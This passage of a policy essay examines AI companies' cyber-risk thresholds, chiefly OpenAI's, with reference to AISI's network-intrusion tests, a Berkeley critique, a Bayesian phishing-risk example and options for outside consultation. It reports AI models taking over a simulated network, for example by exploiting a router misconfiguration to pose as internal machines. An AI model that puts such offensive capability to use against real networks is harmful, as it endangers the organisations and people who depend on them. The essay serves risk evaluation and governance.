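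Still, a practitioner could reasonably deny that Zero Energy was fully hardened. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as testers usually do, but the network was also easier to attack than it might have been:

- Neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
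- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip part of the intended defence.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most companies.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, didn't see the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points can be true because "hardened" can mean either better protected than average or able to stop a capable attacker.

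A developer could turn AISI's description into a threshold. For example, a model might cross it by taking over a network with the listed protections in at least half of its attempts, starting without login details and with a budget of $500. By Help Net Security's figures, Sol would not cross this threshold, but both Astra models probably would, since the median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The $500 limit is arbitrary, but critics could dispute a number like that and testers could check it.

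Such a precise threshold would also become outdated quickly, and a company could start to treat one practice network as representative of all real ones. It might be better to keep a general threshold in the framework and define its terms in an annex that the company updates more often.

The annex could even require tests to include active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a simulated technology company with about 20 machines, where defenders get 30 minutes to prepare before the attackers start. A test like that could answer one of the questions that The Last Ones left open.

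### Five faults in the industry's thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise companies' cyber thresholds more generally. They work at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and their January paper finds five common faults:

- **Too much attention to novel threats.** Companies concentrate on rare, spectacular attacks and may miss ordinary ones that AI makes cheaper.
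- **Yes-or-no cut-offs.** A model counts as risky above the line and safe below it, with no estimate of how likely harm is.
- **Vague qualifiers.** Words such as "meaningful", "significant" and "reasonably" allow each reader a different interpretation.
- **Unclear baselines.** If a company compares each model with the previous generation of AI, a series of small steps can make a dangerous ability seem normal.
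- **Imprecise scope.** A threshold may not say whether it describes the model alone, a model helping a novice or a model helping an expert.

The complaints about qualifiers and scope clearly apply to OpenAI's High threshold, as the example of The Last Ones shows. The complaint about cut-offs is partly fair. OpenAI says it uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not just a test score, but its staff must still decide yes or no.

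The complaint about baselines fits Microsoft, which counts existing AI models as part of the baseline, better than it fits OpenAI or Google.

Jackson and colleagues approve of numerical thresholds. Magic, an AI company, would count a model as dangerous if it cut the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold for an expert attacker. OpenAI's beta framework also had a numerical threshold, a doubling of attackers' productivity. They say nobody knows why OpenAI removed it, but a simple explanation is that it belonged to the medium level, which OpenAI abolished.

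### How a Bayesian network would estimate the risk

The paper's alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a probability attached to each possible state. An arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the probabilities of the second. The builders choose the variables and arrows, give starting probabilities to the variables with no arrows pointing to them, and estimate how the others depend on the variables that point to them. Software then calculates the probability of the final outcome and updates it when new evidence arrives.

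Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get passwords or other information. Their sketch links factors such as an AI model's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

A smaller network with partly invented numbers shows how the arithmetic works. In one experiment the paper cites, 54% of people clicked when AI had researched and written the message, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Suppose AI personalises 30% of all phishing emails, and filters miss 20% of those but only 10% of the rest. The chance that an email gets a click is then:

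0.3 × 0.2 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.12 ≈ 4.1%

If a new model let attackers personalise 80% of their emails, the chance would rise to 8.9%. That would exceed the developer's limit if it had been set at 5%. If better filters then halved the share of AI-written emails that get through, the chance would fall to 4.6%, so the developer can also use the network to help decide which defence to improve.

An investigator who knew only that someone had clicked on an email could also use the calculation to judge how likely it was that AI had helped write it. In the original case, AI wrote only 30% of the emails but 79% of those that got a click.

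Outside specialists would help by estimating numbers that nobody has measured. The builders can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a small set of real cases. If a specialist thinks filters miss 20% of AI-written emails, and the builders give that opinion the weight of ten cases, it counts as two misses in ten. If a trial then finds 12 misses in 40 emails, the combined estimate is (2 + 12) / (10 + 40), or 28%. The trial data count for more, but the specialist's opinion still affects the result. The builders can also record whose opinion they used and how much it changed the result, which companies leave out when they only thank "experts" in general terms.

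This method still requires judgement. Someone has to choose the 5%, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which risks are intolerable is a question for society, not statistics. They built only small, illustrative networks and found no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. Experts may disagree, and someone has to revise the network's structure as attacks change.

Phishing is also a relatively easy case because researchers have much more data about it than about an AI system that invents a new way to attack a power grid. For now, a Bayesian network seems more useful for showing where specialists disagree than for replacing High and Critical.

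### Why consult outsiders?

The most direct reason to involve independent specialists is that they know how attackers behave and which defences real organisations use. AISI has its own cyber expertise but still sought help from SpecterOps and the NCSC. According to Jackson and colleagues, governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit made the broader argument that companies, civil society, academics and the international community should contribute to risk thresholds.

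This knowledge matters for thresholds because testers need to know what they are trying to establish. AISI could run The Last Ones repeatedly and still not learn whether a network with no defenders counts as "reasonably hardened". That remains a problem even if, as a developer could argue, the knowledge matters more for tests and outsiders already help with those.

Outside readers have found problems in OpenAI's text before. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2023 beta, objected that a model had to defeat "all software projects" to count as critical, and suggested "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage" instead. More than a year later, in version 2, OpenAI changed the phrase to "many" hardened systems, though this doesn't show that it took the idea from the critique.

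The critique also includes a biologist's complaint that OpenAI seemed to have designed its biology evaluations without consulting any scientist. The critique's author thought this was too harsh, since the beta wasn't yet meant to be a set of working instructions. That defence is fair for an early draft, but less so for a framework that a company uses to decide whether to release a model.

Independent specialists could also help because companies have an incentive to interpret their thresholds in their own favour. If "hardened" means a network that almost nobody can break into, fewer models will reach High and fewer launches will need extra safeguards. An independent specialist has nothing to gain from that reading. The same critique suggested adding outside members to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and giving the group the power to block a risky release.

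Independent specialists might not make the plans better, because the company chooses its advisers and can ignore them. Publishing their advice would help, because the company would then have to explain publicly why it had rejected the advice. Companies also don't always give in to commercial pressure. For example, OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though the rating brought delays and restrictions.

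One argument for involving outside specialists is that it builds public trust. OpenAI says in its framework that it works with internal and external experts partly "to build confidence" that it is meeting its commitments. However, a list of respected names could increase trust without improving the plan.

Specialists also don't represent everyone at risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that people mostly don't choose to be exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks and are far removed from the companies and governments that control the risk. A network defender may know how to protect a hospital, but she can't consent to the danger on behalf of its patients. The public therefore has more reason to trust a plan when it can see what the specialists advised and how the company responded.

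### Why keep the drafting inside?

Developers have some good reasons to be cautious, including the need for secrecy. A detailed threat scenario could help an attacker, and early evidence about an unreleased model could help a competitor. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact published results to protect intellectual property or safety.

Outside specialists could do much of the drafting without seeing any secrets. The thresholds become public anyway, and nobody needs access to a model to define a hardened network. Where the evidence is sensitive, a company can consult people who have signed a confidentiality agreement or hold a security clearance. OpenAI already plans to consult US officials about nuclear risks, taking account of the rules on classified information.

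A stronger objection is that consultation could be too slow. OpenAI wrote that "attackers will not wait" when arguing for giving defenders access to its models in its April 2026 action plan, and a developer could make the same argument against a long consultation. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A committee that spent a year defining "hardened" might produce a definition for models no longer in use.

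OpenAI's timetable weakens this objection. The company took 16 months to replace the beta version of its framework, and announced a further rewrite 16 months after that. A four-week review would have added little to either period. In an emergency, a company could also change its safeguards immediately and ask for comments on the permanent text afterwards.

A developer might also say that it already employs excellent security staff, who know its models better than any outside specialist. Outsiders may well repeat much of what those staff would say.

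A company's own security team mostly sees attacks on that company and misuse of its products. A specialist who investigates break-ins for many clients sees different targets and different mistakes. Employees may also find it hard to tell the executive who decides on a launch that the definition of "hardened" is too easy to meet.

Security specialists, in turn, may know little about AI. OpenAI notes in its framework that the independent experts it may consult "may not necessarily be AI experts". Someone used to testing ordinary software might wrongly conclude from a few failed attempts that a model can't carry out an attack. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview kept improving as AISI let it process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides text). The newer version, also called Mythos Preview, did better still.

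This limitation is a good reason to have security specialists work with people who evaluate AI models, rather than to leave the specialists out. OpenAI doesn't treat it as a reason to exclude them either, since it mentions the limitation while explaining when it might ask for their opinion.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may exaggerate particular threats to increase demand. A firm that sells protection could benefit from a frightening threat scenario, while a firm that builds products on OpenAI's models might prefer a threshold that won't delay the next model.

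Praise from business partners should also be read with some care. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* quotes Gavin Kliger, chief executive of Cathedral, as saying OpenAI is "setting an important example" by partnering with outside security firms. He may be right, but Cathedral is one of those firms. The article also reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion over six months to subsidise access for organisations that protect essential services. Many of the people best qualified to criticise OpenAI's plans may soon work for organisations that receive these subsidies.

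A developer can reduce the problem of conflicted advisers by publishing their interests and including people who do no business with it, such as some academics and government specialists. Excluding everyone with a conflict would be impractical, and the developer, which has the largest financial interest, would still write the plan.

Consultation could also make it less clear who is responsible. If a panel approves a threshold that later proves too weak, the company can blame the panel, and the panel's members can say they only gave advice. At OpenAI, leadership currently accepts any remaining risk. It should continue to do so, but specialists should sign or publish their advice and leadership should respond to it. The public would then know more than it does now about who was responsible.

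The most serious danger is that a company consults people for show. It could hold one meeting, change nothing and thank "external experts" in the announcement. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* warned of this risk, saying that the beta's promises of outside feedback and audits would be "easy to ignore" if OpenAI didn't mean them. OpenAI later dropped its general promise of independent audits. This risk is a reason to publish the advice, because otherwise readers couldn't tell a useful consultation from a worthless one.

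### What can other fields tell us?

Engineers and scientists have found ways to use expert judgement when disasters are rare and data are scarce. Jackson and colleagues describe three examples:

- In ecology, researchers used Bayesian networks to turn experts' opinions into risk estimates even without field data.
- In shipping, where collisions are rare but can be catastrophic, researchers used them to check models built from expert knowledge.
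- In industrial plants, researchers modelled how a small failure in one unit can spread to others and become a major accident.

Cyber planners face similar problems, since the worst AI-enabled attacks haven't happened and a failure in one system can spread to others. The examples suggest that experts can provide usable estimates. But the examples concern risk models, not consultation on a safety plan, and a better model doesn't necessarily lead to fewer accidents.

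*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives a more troubling example, the 1986 launch of the Space Shuttle Challenger. Its engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't veto it, and the decision-makers were under political pressure. The critique argues that a system of vetoes would have prevented the disaster. Nobody can be sure of that, but the case shows that expert knowledge may achieve nothing if decision-makers can ignore it.

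To find out whether outside advice improves a cyber-risk plan, researchers would need to compare what companies did before and after outsiders changed the text. They would still have trouble isolating the effect of the advice, because companies that ask for criticism may also be more careful in other ways.

### Four forms of consultation

A developer could consult outsiders through a named council, a public comment period, a confidential review with a published statement, or a standards body. The comparison below is a judgement based on the arguments above and on how similar arrangements have worked.

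| | Named council | Public comment | Confidential review with published statement | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Deep but narrow | Broad but uneven | Deep, and based on private evidence | Broad, across companies and fields |
| Commercial independence | Depends on who appoints and pays members | Good, because anyone can criticise | Depends on who chooses and pays reviewers | Mixed, since large companies may dominate |
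| Public trust | Good if members can speak freely | Good if the developer replies | Good if reviewers control the statement | Good if the process is open |
| Secrecy | Manageable | Poor for threat details | Good | Manageable for general definitions |
| Speed | Fast once it exists | Several weeks | Several weeks | Slow |
| Knowledge of AI | The developer can choose a mix | Uneven | The developer can choose a mix | Usually possible to include |
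| Accountability | Unclear if the council seems to approve the plan | Clear, because the developer decides | Clear if the statement separates advice from the decision | Shared, so no single company feels fully responsible |
| Risk of decoration | High if its advice stays private | Moderate | Low if the developer must answer the statement | Low if companies have to apply the standard |

A council of named specialists gives a developer regular access to people who come to know its models, and readers can check the members for conflicts of interest. But members who want to be invited back may soften their criticism. A developer can also announce a council without naming its members or publishing their advice, as OpenAI did with its Frontier Risk Council.

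Public comment works well for wording that contains no secrets. Anthropic clarified two passages of its policy, with very little effort, after readers pointed out problems. A formal comment period would add a deadline and a published reply, so critics would know whether the company had considered their points. The main weakness of public comment is that commenters can't see the private evidence behind a threshold.

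In a confidential review, the specialists can examine that evidence and then publish their conclusions. METR's Hugging Face investigation is a useful model, although it took place after an incident, because METR could say publicly if OpenAI had made important redactions without explanation. Reviewers of a draft plan should have at least that right, and they should also be able to say which recommendations the company rejected.

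A standards body could write one definition of "hardened" for every developer, so that no company gained an advantage by choosing a looser one. In its October 2026 blueprint, OpenAI calls for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability, and a shared vocabulary for thresholds would fit that aim. But the body would need to revise its definitions quickly, and companies might agree on a low standard that they all already met.

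The best choice for OpenAI's current rewrite is probably a confidential review followed by public comment. A small group of security specialists and AI evaluators, including some without commercial ties to OpenAI, could spend a few weeks reviewing the threat scenarios and the terms that caused problems in AISI's tests. OpenAI could then publish the draft with the group's statement and allow a month for comments. These two steps would delay the new framework by perhaps two or three months, during which OpenAI could keep its stricter safeguards for Astra. A standards body could take over the shared definitions later, once developers had tried them on real models.
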